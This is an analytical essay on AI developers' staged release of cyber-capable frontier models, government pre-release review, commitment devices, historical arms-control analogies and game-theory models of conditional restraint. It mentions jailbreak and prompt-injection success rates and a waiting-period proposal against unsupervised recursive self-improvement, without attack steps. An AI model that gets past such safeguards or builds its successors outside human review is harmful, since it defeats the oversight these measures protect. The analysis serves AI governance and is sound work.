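Google said that outside testers had unlocked less than 1 percent of the biological sub-tasks they tried. Attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads succeeded 0.7 percent of the time on one benchmark. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) gives both figures but none for requests to hack into systems, the danger that had led Google to hold the model back.

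| Step | Date in 2026 | How it was decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opens Trusted Access for Cyber | February | Planned in advance for models that might reach "High" |
| OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to its highest tier | April | Case by case, a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Case by case, after a promise of better safeguards |
| Mythos 5 returns to some US organisations | June | Government approval |
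| OpenAI tightens controls on Astra | August | Trigger named in advance, the "Critical" level |
| OpenAI releases Astra in two versions | September | Case by case |
| Google gives Argon to vetted defenders | September | Case by case, after Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted similar models |
| Google releases Argon generally | October | Case by case |

The two triggers that OpenAI named in advance led to extra controls or to special access for defenders. In these releases, no company published a measurable condition for ending a restriction and then acted when that condition was met. No company said in advance that a rival's release would be its reason to widen access. Where one release closely followed another, the order of events shows at most that the companies were watching each other.

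### What US vetting does

The United States now has two overlapping arrangements for testing models before release. CAISI has agreements with individual companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The executive order of 2 June set up a separate process led by the National Security Agency (NSA).

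The NSA uses classified tests of cyber capability to identify covered frontier models. After a review of up to 30 days, the government and the developer can jointly choose the trusted partners who get the model next, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The review therefore falls between the government testers' and vetted defenders' stages, well before general release.

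The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit, so completing the review does not give a developer formal approval. The developer reaches the end of a waiting period it had accepted and gets the government's help in picking its first users. The order does not stop the government from suspending the model later under export law, as it did with Fable 5.

In practice the government's view has mattered much more. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That month the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the review windows and the tier of trusted partners could become requirements that companies feel bound to meet. In September, Bloomberg reported that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until US authorities considered them secure.

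Outsiders can't tell what standard the government applies, because it has not published the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official saying it was complete by the August deadline, but *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the public still hadn't seen it. According to people briefed on the text, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limit its own employees' access, which is stricter than ordinary internal use.

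The framework excludes open models and explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release. The exemption therefore covers the publication of weights, the only irreversible stage, where a prior check matters most. It also gives developers who want to avoid review a reason to publish their weights, though few companies would give away their best product to avoid a 30-day delay.

A government that controls this stage can also shut out another government's testers. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as reversing a policy that had required White House approval first. Anthropic had reportedly not shared the latest version of Mythos with AISI or explained why. Narayan was confident about the new arrangement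 but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would make the review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the NSA each covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That default would protect companies from an indefinite wait, but would also let an untested model through whenever the agency had too few testers.

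### Where the stages fail

The more users a programme admits, the more often screening will let in the wrong ones. If one account in 1,000 is stolen or misused each year, a programme with 800 accounts (40 organisations with 20 users each) can expect less than one case a year, while one with 13,000 accounts (650 organisations of the same size) can expect 13. Rules like Google's on logins and tracking should lower the rate, but a holder that wants to protect more defenders still has to accept more misuse or spend more on monitoring accounts.

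Identity checks also establish only who a user is. OpenAI wrote in May that widening access responsibly requires more confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised. That is hard to check. In OpenAI's own example, the request to attack a live server gave only the server's address and no sign that the user had permission. Checking is harder still when customers reach a model through another company's platform or under terms that stop OpenAI from keeping their data, and OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the permissive models in those cases.

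Filters on the public version block many defenders because most people who ask about hacking have legitimate reasons. Suppose Laboratory A's public model receives a million security requests a day, 1,000 of them malicious. A filter that catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest will stop 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. About 95 percent of the blocked requests are legitimate, and 50 malicious requests still get through.

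Vetted access can help the defenders among them, and OpenAI's refusal message in the React example includes an invitation to apply. Applying works for a security team with time to fill in a form, but less well for people responding to an attack, as Hugging Face's staff were in July. Some of the people affected don't do security work. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's monitor may slow, pause or stop legitimate activity, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity.

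Companies also face pressure to widen access before they have the evidence, partly because some people believe restriction won't work for long. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026) reports that in April Wendi Whitmore, a senior security executive at Palo Alto Networks, predicted that similar capabilities would leak or appear in open-source models within weeks. Z.ai did not announce GLM-5.3 until August, about four months after Mythos Preview, so a company that had widened access because of her prediction would have given up most of its defenders' head start.

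Commercial plans also push toward wider access. Google announced Argon's prices for ordinary customers on 30 September, while it was still adjusting the guardrails for them. The 13 days that followed were shorter than the two weeks that open-source maintainers took on average to patch a serious flaw from Project Glasswing. The short interval matters less if the guardrails work, because the public version won't help attackers find or exploit unpatched flaws.

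A trial with vetted defenders gives little evidence about whether safeguards will hold. Fairwind partners who had Argon without cyber guardrails could report how well it found flaws, but they had no filters to get past. Google said its own testers and outside testers had attacked the safeguards. Anthropic's experience suggests that people may still get past safeguards soon after a public release, since the order that shut down Fable 5 came on its third day.

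Laboratory A could therefore plan how to restrict access as carefully as it plans how to widen it. Before general release, it could promise that if outside testers confirm a jailbreak that enables the 32-step attack, it will send all security requests from the public to a weaker model within a day and keep vetted defenders on the full one. It would restore the public version only after the same testers had failed to repeat the jailbreak. Ordinary customers would lose one function for a while, but Laboratory A would not have to choose between leaving the jailbreak usable and switching the model off for everyone.

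## What makes the promise believable

Laboratory A would lose sales as soon as it had to restrict its model after a jailbreak, and it loses sales every month that it waits for a rival to reach 3 in 10. Outsiders therefore have reason to doubt that it will wait until the trigger fires. If Laboratory A also wants the trigger to deter a rival, the rival has to believe that Laboratory A will carry out its threat once the trigger fires.

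Suppose Laboratory A warns a rival that if it publishes the weights of a model that scores 3 in 10, Laboratory A will open its own stronger model to everyone the next day. The rival would lose customers, so it has a reason to hold back if it believes the threat. The threat is easy to believe if general release would earn Laboratory A $40 million a month, but that revenue also makes it hard to believe that Laboratory A will keep waiting if the rival holds back. If release would bring lawsuits and little revenue, people would trust Laboratory A to wait, but the rival could ignore the threat.

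In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the promise to wait as it applies to states. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One answer is a costly signal, such as a public promise that would damage the government's reputation if broken. The other is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the promise difficult or impossible to break.

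Costly signals work less well when the gain from breaking a promise is about to grow. Suppose breaking its promise would cost Laboratory A $300 million in lost customers and legal claims. That would deter an early release worth $100 million, but not one worth $2 billion after a new model is developed. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge may change, or may come to want different things as more power comes within reach.

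The penalty also depends on whether the audience wants the promise kept. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Laboratory A's customers are in a similar position, since many of them would like the unrestricted model sooner.

### NATO's missile decision of 1979

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. The United States had no comparable missiles there. On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers adopted the dual-track decision. The United States would deploy 572 missiles in five European countries from 1983, and meanwhile offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. The ministers said they would review how many missiles NATO needed in light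 of concrete results from the talks.

The 572 missiles were 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all for West Germany, and 464 slower cruise missiles for West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. They would be deployed by default, so the Soviet Union had to agree to something to stop them.

Moscow had reason to doubt that NATO would accept a deal. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, and many of his officials distrusted arms control. European governments had told their voters there would be talks, and they pressed him to hold them. Reagan offered to cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types. Critics thought he had designed the offer for Moscow to refuse. Talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. The following July the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that excluded the Pershing IIs and set equal limits on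 launchers for the other missiles in Europe, but both governments rejected it.

Soviet leaders could also hope that NATO would never deploy. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and about half a million in The Hague two years later. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor who had done much to bring about the decision, lost office in 1982, and his party turned against the decision. His successor, Helmut Kohl, supported it and won an election in March 1983. The first cruise missiles reached Britain on 14 November. The West German parliament approved deployment on 22 November by 286 votes to 226, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

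The Dutch government, under heavy pressure at home, set a numerical trigger of its own. In June 1984 it announced that it would accept its 48 missiles if, on 1 November 1985, the Soviet Union had more than the 378 SS-20s deployed at the time of the announcement. Shortly before the deadline, Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, said he had cut the number in the European zone back to its June 1984 level of 243. But the Dutch limit covered missiles everywhere, including Asia, and NATO counted 441. The government agreed to deploy, but the weapons never arrived because a treaty came first.

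Negotiations resumed in March 1985. On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which required both countries to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

People still disagree about what caused this outcome. Reagan and Margaret Thatcher credited NATO's firmness. Gorbachev partly supported this view in his memoirs, where he called the SS-20 deployment a reckless adventure by his predecessors and compared the Pershing II to a pistol held to his country's head. Peace campaigners could reply that they had demanded a Europe free of such missiles before Reagan proposed it, and that their pressure had kept Western governments at the table. Others emphasize Gorbachev's own role. Two earlier Soviet leaders had faced the same NATO missiles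 without signing a treaty, while he wanted to reduce military spending and was willing to accept inspectors and a much larger share of the missile cuts.

The timing favours this last explanation, though the deployed missiles gave Gorbachev something to trade for. The threat failed as a deterrent because it did not make the Soviet Union hold back before NATO carried it out. The Soviet Union roughly doubled its SS-20 force between the 1979 decision and the first deployments, even though NATO's threat turned out to be sincere.

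NATO's promise outlasted changes of government in Washington and Bonn. The allies had made the decision jointly, so a leader who wanted to drop either track had to face other governments that had taken political risks for it. A company that writes its own policy usually has no such partners.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban if the Soviet Union also stopped. The talks began on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its pledge, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then all refrained from testing for almost three years.

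No treaty required this. Eisenhower extended the American pledge to the end of 1959. In August of that year the Soviet government declared that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did, which made Western testing the trigger for its own. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that from the new year the United States would consider itself free to test, but would not do so without announcing it first. The United States did not test for the next 20 months, although it had promised only to give notice. The Soviet Union, which had promised to wait for the West to test first, announced on 30 August 1961 that it was resuming. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest explosion people have ever made.

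The Soviet government could use France's tests, which began in February 1960, as an excuse because it had warned that it might treat an ally's tests as Western tests. The United States and Britain, the two Western parties to the talks, had not resumed testing. A rival trigger can go wrong in the same way if it does not specify whether a competitor's partner or subsidiary counts.

Khrushchev had told his scientists in July that they would resume testing in the autumn. Andrei Sakharov objected in a note, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The Americans did not know any of this before the announcement. They tested underground on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets did. That March, Kennedy had told the country that it could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or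 hold large laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. He said he would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly. This readiness made it easier to believe that the United States would keep to the ban, because it would lose less time if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, and that it would respond to a violation, because Moscow knew the United States could.

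Being ready to respond did not oblige anyone to do so. In July 1993 President Clinton extended a later moratorium and said that if another country tested, he would direct the Energy Department to prepare to test. China tested that October. Clinton ordered the preparations, but the United States did not test, because he was trying to negotiate a complete ban. Like Eisenhower in 1958, he had something to lose by responding. A holder whose rival trigger is narrowly met may also prefer not to respond, so rivals are likely to see the threatened response as possible but not certain.

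Laboratory A could easily copy the readiness policy. While it waited, it could finish the filters, customer checks and computing contracts for a general release, and ask an outside team to rehearse the release. Rivals would then expect it to act within days. But vetted defenders might suspect from these preparations that a general release was imminent.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei described four restrictions that Anthropic had placed on itself. One was a six-week delay to the start of pretraining for its next model, from November to January. CyberScoop combined this with another of the restrictions and reported it as a delay to a public release.

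| Restriction | What ends it | What customers could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Next model's pretraining starts at least six weeks late | Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment, in January at the earliest | Nothing directly |
| General release of some new models on hold | Misuse filters meet Anthropic's standard | The release date |
| Limited internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic finishes its tests and strengthens its monitoring | Nothing |
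| No capability research with a new frontier model | 14 days pass after training | Nothing |

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January. The delay therefore has an earliest end date but no published standard for ending it. In the same essay, Amodei made the much larger promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever no longer believed AI could be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of why the company would notice that it had lost this belief, or why it would then stop.

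Anthropic also made immediate sacrifices. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay considered such measures a reason to see the announcement as more than a postponement.

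Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't audit the delay because they never saw the original start date and won't see when training begins. Even accurate dates wouldn't show that the delay slowed Anthropic's work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks and the computing power on their later training anyway. METR's finding that three unreleased Anthropic models had finished training between July and October is consistent with this, but it doesn't show what the company had planned for November.

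The best evidence for the delay is that Anthropic disclosed it before the company had an essay to promote. Tech Trenches reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, said the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. The disclosure was in the section on risks to investors, where a false statement would expose Anthropic to legal action, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something. The prospectus can't show whether the delay was costly, because it describes the company's own plans.

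Other replies rely on people inside the company. One commenter thought that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, someone would blow the whistle. A delay that moves more than 100 people to new work is harder to fake than a date on a calendar, because so many employees would know. Independent evaluators embedded at Anthropic could also compare the training schedule with the records of what its computers were running, if the company let them see both and publish a yes-or-no answer on whether they matched.

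Another commenter argued that faking a pause would throw away Anthropic's reputation for very little gain, so they expected the company to be honest unless it was within a few months of superintelligence. That exception is Patell and Guest's power shift problem. Anthropic's reputation is a good reason to believe it about a six-week pause in 2026, but a weaker reason to believe a later promise that could decide which company wins.

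The share price is weak evidence of how costly the delay was. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But a major index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, and Tech Trenches acknowledges it can't separate the two effects.

### The proposed waiting period

Amodei's 14-day rule is a small version of a law he wants. Under that law, a developer that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention. The wait gives people time to examine each model before it helps make the next.

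In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time this would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might automate its own development. His estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume developers apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
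|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In this model, the first milestone slips by roughly one waiting period and the second by up to about two, so the waits add little total delay even with many new AI models. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. He supports the proposal but wants a longer waiting period.

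He estimates a much smaller effect for the six-week training delay, which postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continued while the training run was on hold. The delay may therefore be a real sacrifice of the company's place in the race and still give the public very little extra time.

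Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of rapid self-improvement and far more dangerous AI. Six such waits add up to 12 weeks, or less if some work on the next generation can continue without the new model.

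The 14-day rule is easier to check than whether a company is satisfied, because it sets a number. An evaluator could search the records for research jobs that used the new model before the fifteenth day. But the rule exempts work on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and Tech Trenches points out that the company decides what falls under the exemption. If a team uses the new model to remove errors from the data that teach the next one to behave well, and the cleaner data also make that model better at mathematics, the rule doesn't specify whether this is safety work. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge such cases but does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log.

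The law would also have trouble defining which models count. A developer could split one big advance into five small ones and say that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. Applying the wait to every improvement, as Lifland assumes, would remove this loophole, but the agency enforcing it would have to track far more models.

### Devices that survive a change of mind

Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Somebody could still undo any mechanism that a holder added to its promise, and the mechanisms differ mainly in who could undo them.

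| Device | Who can undo it | Does it survive a change of mind by the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The company | No |
| Approval by a board or trust | Its members, or whoever can replace them | Yes, if they disagree with the executive |
| Contract | Both parties together, or one that pays damages | Partly |
| Shares that gain votes if the company breaks its promise | Whoever holds them, by agreement with the company | Mostly |
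| Outside custody of a key to the model | The custodians, or a company that trains another model | Yes, for that model |
| Statute | The legislature, and an agency where the law allows | Yes |

Publishing a promise lets others see when it is broken, which is useful even when it doesn't prevent the break. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its implied promise to pause. Critics could compare the two versions of the policy line by line, but their criticism did not stop the company. A published promise is therefore best when the holder expects to want to keep it and needs only to reassure others.

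Requiring board approval adds people who must agree, but they may share the chief executive's interests or answer to the same investors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent because its members have no financial stake in the company. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company's founders wanted this option in case the experiment went badly. The trustees can therefore resist an executive who has changed his mind, but not nearly all the shareholders.

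For Laboratory A, the trust would be most useful if it had to approve any change to the trigger as well as each release. Otherwise, an executive barred from releasing early could get around the restriction by redefining "publicly available". A six-month delay before any change took effect would also help, since the current trigger would still apply to the model that prompted the change.

A contract gives someone outside the company the right to sue if the company breaks its promise. Laboratory A could agree to pay its vetted defenders $300 million if it opened the unrestricted model to others before the trigger fired. But it would pay and release the model anyway once release was worth more than that. The defenders could also sell their consent to an early release, and the public, which benefits from the delay, would have no say in the price.

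The parties to a contract can rewrite a tripwire before it is triggered if they both want to, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. Their agreement let OpenAI's board declare that the company had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, which made it harder for OpenAI to trigger the term by itself.

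Share structures can make a breach much more expensive. Laboratory A could give a safety organisation a large block of shares that carry no votes unless the company releases early, when they would give the organisation control. Executives and ordinary shareholders could not cancel the block without the holder's consent. However, the holder would stand to gain billions if the company broke its promise, or could trade the block away for something else it wanted. A test error could also trigger the transfer of control by mistake, so investors would demand a condition that a court could apply without having to resolve disputes about benchmarks.

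An outside custodian comes closer to Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantee. Laboratory A could encrypt the weights of the unrestricted model and split the key among three organisations, any two of which would have to agree before the laboratory's computers could run the model for new customers. Even a unanimous board could not release the model without their agreement. But the company would still need to run the model for vetted defenders, so it would have to build hardware that could serve them and not new customers. Its engineers could also train a similar model without the lock. Patell and Guest count escrow among their more speculative mechanisms for states.

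Custody could also make the threat half of the promise credible. If an agent kept a copy of the weights with orders to publish them when the trigger fired, the holder could not back out as Eisenhower and Clinton did. But the agent would be a target for thieves, and one false trigger would release the model permanently. For a dangerous capability, an automatic response therefore makes sense only if it grants access that the holder can later withdraw.

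A statute does not depend on the company's wishes. Private devices can only worsen the consequences of breaking a promise. A law that binds every developer also reduces the gain from breaking it, because a company that waits 60 days does not fall behind others that must wait as well. According to Mathur, Amodei makes a related argument for legislation, that one careless company could put the public at risk even if most developers kept to safety standards.

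Governments change their minds too. A new administration dropped the January 2025 regulation on model weights within four months. An act of Congress is harder to repeal than a regulation, but it can lapse, as the 1979 export law did. Amodei's waiting period would let an agency extend it, and perhaps judge which models qualify. A government that favoured faster development might apply the waiting period to very few models.

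State laws could provide a second line of defence. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. But a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Tech Trenches' account of reporting by Politico. It would also have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Two days after the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy official said the company would update the part on state laws.

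The November proposal had no bill text or sponsor, so it does not yet bind anyone. It also needs enforcement. thezvi notes that Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California's law but treats another, its own policy, as the real one. thezvi also expects a reluctant company to find required reports easy to game. A waiting period is harder to game than a report, because a company either used the model in the first 60 days or did not, though someone would have to inspect its records to find out.

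A national law would not bind foreign developers. If Lifland's estimates are right, a 60- to 90-day wait would use up about two months of the American lead over Chinese models by the time AI research was fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do most office work. If that lead is six months, the short end of Amodei's estimate, losing five months of it would leave American developers about one month ahead. Pressure to repeal the law would grow as the lead shrank.

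## What happens when several developers hold back conditionally

Suppose Laboratory A's closest competitor, Laboratory B, makes the same promise, so that each keeps its unrestricted hacking model from the public until the other releases one. If both companies keep their word, neither trigger fires. Whether they do depends on what each could gain by releasing first and how long that gain would last.

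### Two laboratories

Give each company a monthly payoff that combines its revenue with its losses from lawsuits, regulation and any public harm it cares about.

| | Laboratory B holds | Laboratory B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A holds | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Laboratory A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A company that releases alone has the market to itself. When both release, they split the customers, and attackers have two models to choose from. In any single month, each company does better by releasing, since it earns 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other releases. Both would then release and earn 1 a month, although both would prefer the 3 they would earn if both held back.

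The promises can prevent this because the companies will still be rivals next month. Suppose that if Laboratory A breaks its promise, Laboratory B also releases, and neither ever holds back again. Laboratory B needs L months to respond, which includes the time to notice the breach and the time to prepare its own release. Each company values next month's payoff at d times this month's. By keeping its promise, Laboratory A earns

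3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

By breaking it, Laboratory A earns 4 a month for L months and 1 a month from then on, which adds up to

(4 − 3d^L) / (1 − d)

Keeping the promise is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d^L, or

d^L ≥ 1/3

At d = 0.8, the promises are stable with a four-month lag, where d^L is 0.41, but not with a five-month lag, where it is 0.328. A company with d = 0.8 is very impatient, since it values a payoff a year away at 7 percent of the same payoff today. At d = 0.95, the promises would be stable with a lag of 21 months.

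For other payoffs, the condition is d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), where T is a developer's payoff from releasing alone, R is its payoff when both hold, and P is its payoff when both release.

| Change to the payoffs, with d at 0.8 | d^L must be at least | Longest stable lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 4 months |
| Releasing alone pays 6 | 0.60 | 2 months |
| Both holding pays 2 | 0.67 | 1 month |
| Both releasing pays 2 | 0.50 | 3 months |
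| Both releasing costs each company 5 | 0.11 | 9 months |

The last two rows show that the threat to release works better the more both companies dislike a joint release. Companies that would do fairly well after one have little to fear from each other's response.

The payoff of 0 for being left behind doesn't appear in the condition, because Laboratory A was sure that Laboratory B would hold. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a probability q that Laboratory B will keep its promise, and that otherwise Laboratory B will release at once. Holding is then better when

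q(3d^L − 1) ≥ (1 − q)(1 − d^L)

At d = 0.8, Laboratory A needs to be 12.5 percent confident in Laboratory B if the lag is one month and 72 percent confident if it is four months.

### What breaks the balance

One measurement error can lead two laboratories to release models they promised to hold back, even if neither meant to break its promise. Suppose Laboratory B sells a weaker public model that succeeds in 20 percent of runs, but Laboratory A's ten-run test records 3 successes and wrongly sets off its trigger. Laboratory A releases its unrestricted model, which correctly sets off Laboratory B's trigger, and Laboratory B releases too. If each laboratory has an independent 5 percent chance of such an error every month, the chance that both will have released within a year is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71 percent.

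Checking the result before acting makes these errors rarer but lengthens the lag. If Laboratory B normally needs three months to respond, a two-month review raises the lag to five months, and at d = 0.8 Laboratory A can then gain by breaking its promise. A response that the company can withdraw, such as wider access to a hosted model, needs less checking first.

Even before it releases anything, a third developer that has promised nothing makes joint restraint between the other two less stable. Suppose Laboratory C has a 25 percent chance each month of putting a comparable model on sale, after which Laboratories A and B will earn the same amount whatever they did before. Future months of joint restraint are then worth less to both, so d(1 − 0.25) = 0.6 replaces 0.8 in the condition, and the longest stable lag falls from four months to two.

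Secret progress has a similar effect. The promises cover only release, so each company can keep improving its model in private. If Laboratory B's model becomes good enough that releasing it alone would pay 10 a month, the promises are stable only if Laboratory A responds within one month. At 12, Laboratory B gains by breaking its promise even if Laboratory A responds after one month. Outsiders can see little of a company's unreleased models, so Laboratory A would probably still believe the old payoffs applied.

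Laboratory A's trigger can also reward a rival for catching up. A government that wants Laboratory A's model for its own hackers could pay a domestic developer to publish one that scores 3 in 10, and Laboratory A would then release one that scores 6 in 10. Laboratory A can remove this incentive by releasing only a version that matches the rival's. A company that sells its own model has a reason to stay below 3 in 10, because it loses customers when Laboratory A responds. But it may still be tempted by the customers both laboratories are turning away, since it would have them to itself until the laboratories could respond.

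### Why firms that would pause together do not

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what makes such an agreement difficult.

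In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also carries a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk at any moment depends on how far the more advanced firm has got, and it disappears once both have stopped.

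Fudenberg and Koh begin with firms that see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational. Each firm compares two percentages: how much a little more development would raise its profits, and how likely that development is to cause a disaster. If another month would add 3 percent to all future profits and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues. If the chance were 4 percent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stopped too. The firms never go beyond the point where the two percentages are equal, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and find it best to stop as well.

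Competition still takes developers further than they would go without it. In one example, the firms share a prize that grows with the technology, and the firm that is ahead gets the larger share. They may continue until the risk of disaster per unit of time reaches β + γ/2, where β is the prize's growth rate and γ measures how strongly being ahead affects the shares. If β is 0.3 and the firms split the prize evenly regardless of who is ahead (γ = 0), they stop when the risk reaches 0.3. If γ is 1 instead, they may continue until it reaches 0.8.

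So rivalry alone makes the firms stop late, but it doesn't make them race forever. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm that stops first now loses ground while its rival continues, and the risk continues too. Each firm would therefore rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If news is fast enough, both firms still stop, and the expected overshoot is of the same order as the average delay. If news is very slow, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone.

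In their numerical example, slow news seems to be a weak explanation by itself. They set the risk so that a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. For every unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74. Because a joint stop is worth so much more, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes on average more than 15 times as long to arrive as the average race lasts.

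Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop does more damage. Suppose each firm may be either rational or of a type that never stops, and news takes two units of time on average to arrive. At the same values as before, if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, both race in every equilibrium and the disaster is certain. Between 9 and 17 percent, two rational firms might stop together or might race. Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the other firm seems likely to hold out. At 50 percent, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

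Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make matters worse. When the chance that the rival is rational is about 8 percent, rational firms can stop together if news takes longer than about 2.3 units on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they can't, because each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the rival has really stopped, and so prefers to wait. Below 0.6 units, news travels quickly enough that a firm can stop first without losing too much.

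In the calculation for Laboratories A and B, a shorter lag always helps. The result differs from that of *Racing to Ruin* because Laboratory B can punish a breach by releasing its own model, while a firm that has stopped in the paper can't threaten anything. Promises about release are closer to the laboratories' situation, since a company can release a finished model at any time. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits a halt to development better, although a six-week delay like Anthropic's is easy to reverse. Fudenberg and Koh leave firms that can restart to later work.

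Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the risk. A firm that believed disaster was unlikely would continue regardless of what its rival did or how closely the two were monitored. For companies that agree about the risk, the model suggests that confidence in the rival matters at least as much as fast detection, and that stopping together at an agreed time is easier than stopping first.

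### Rivals that want each other to lose

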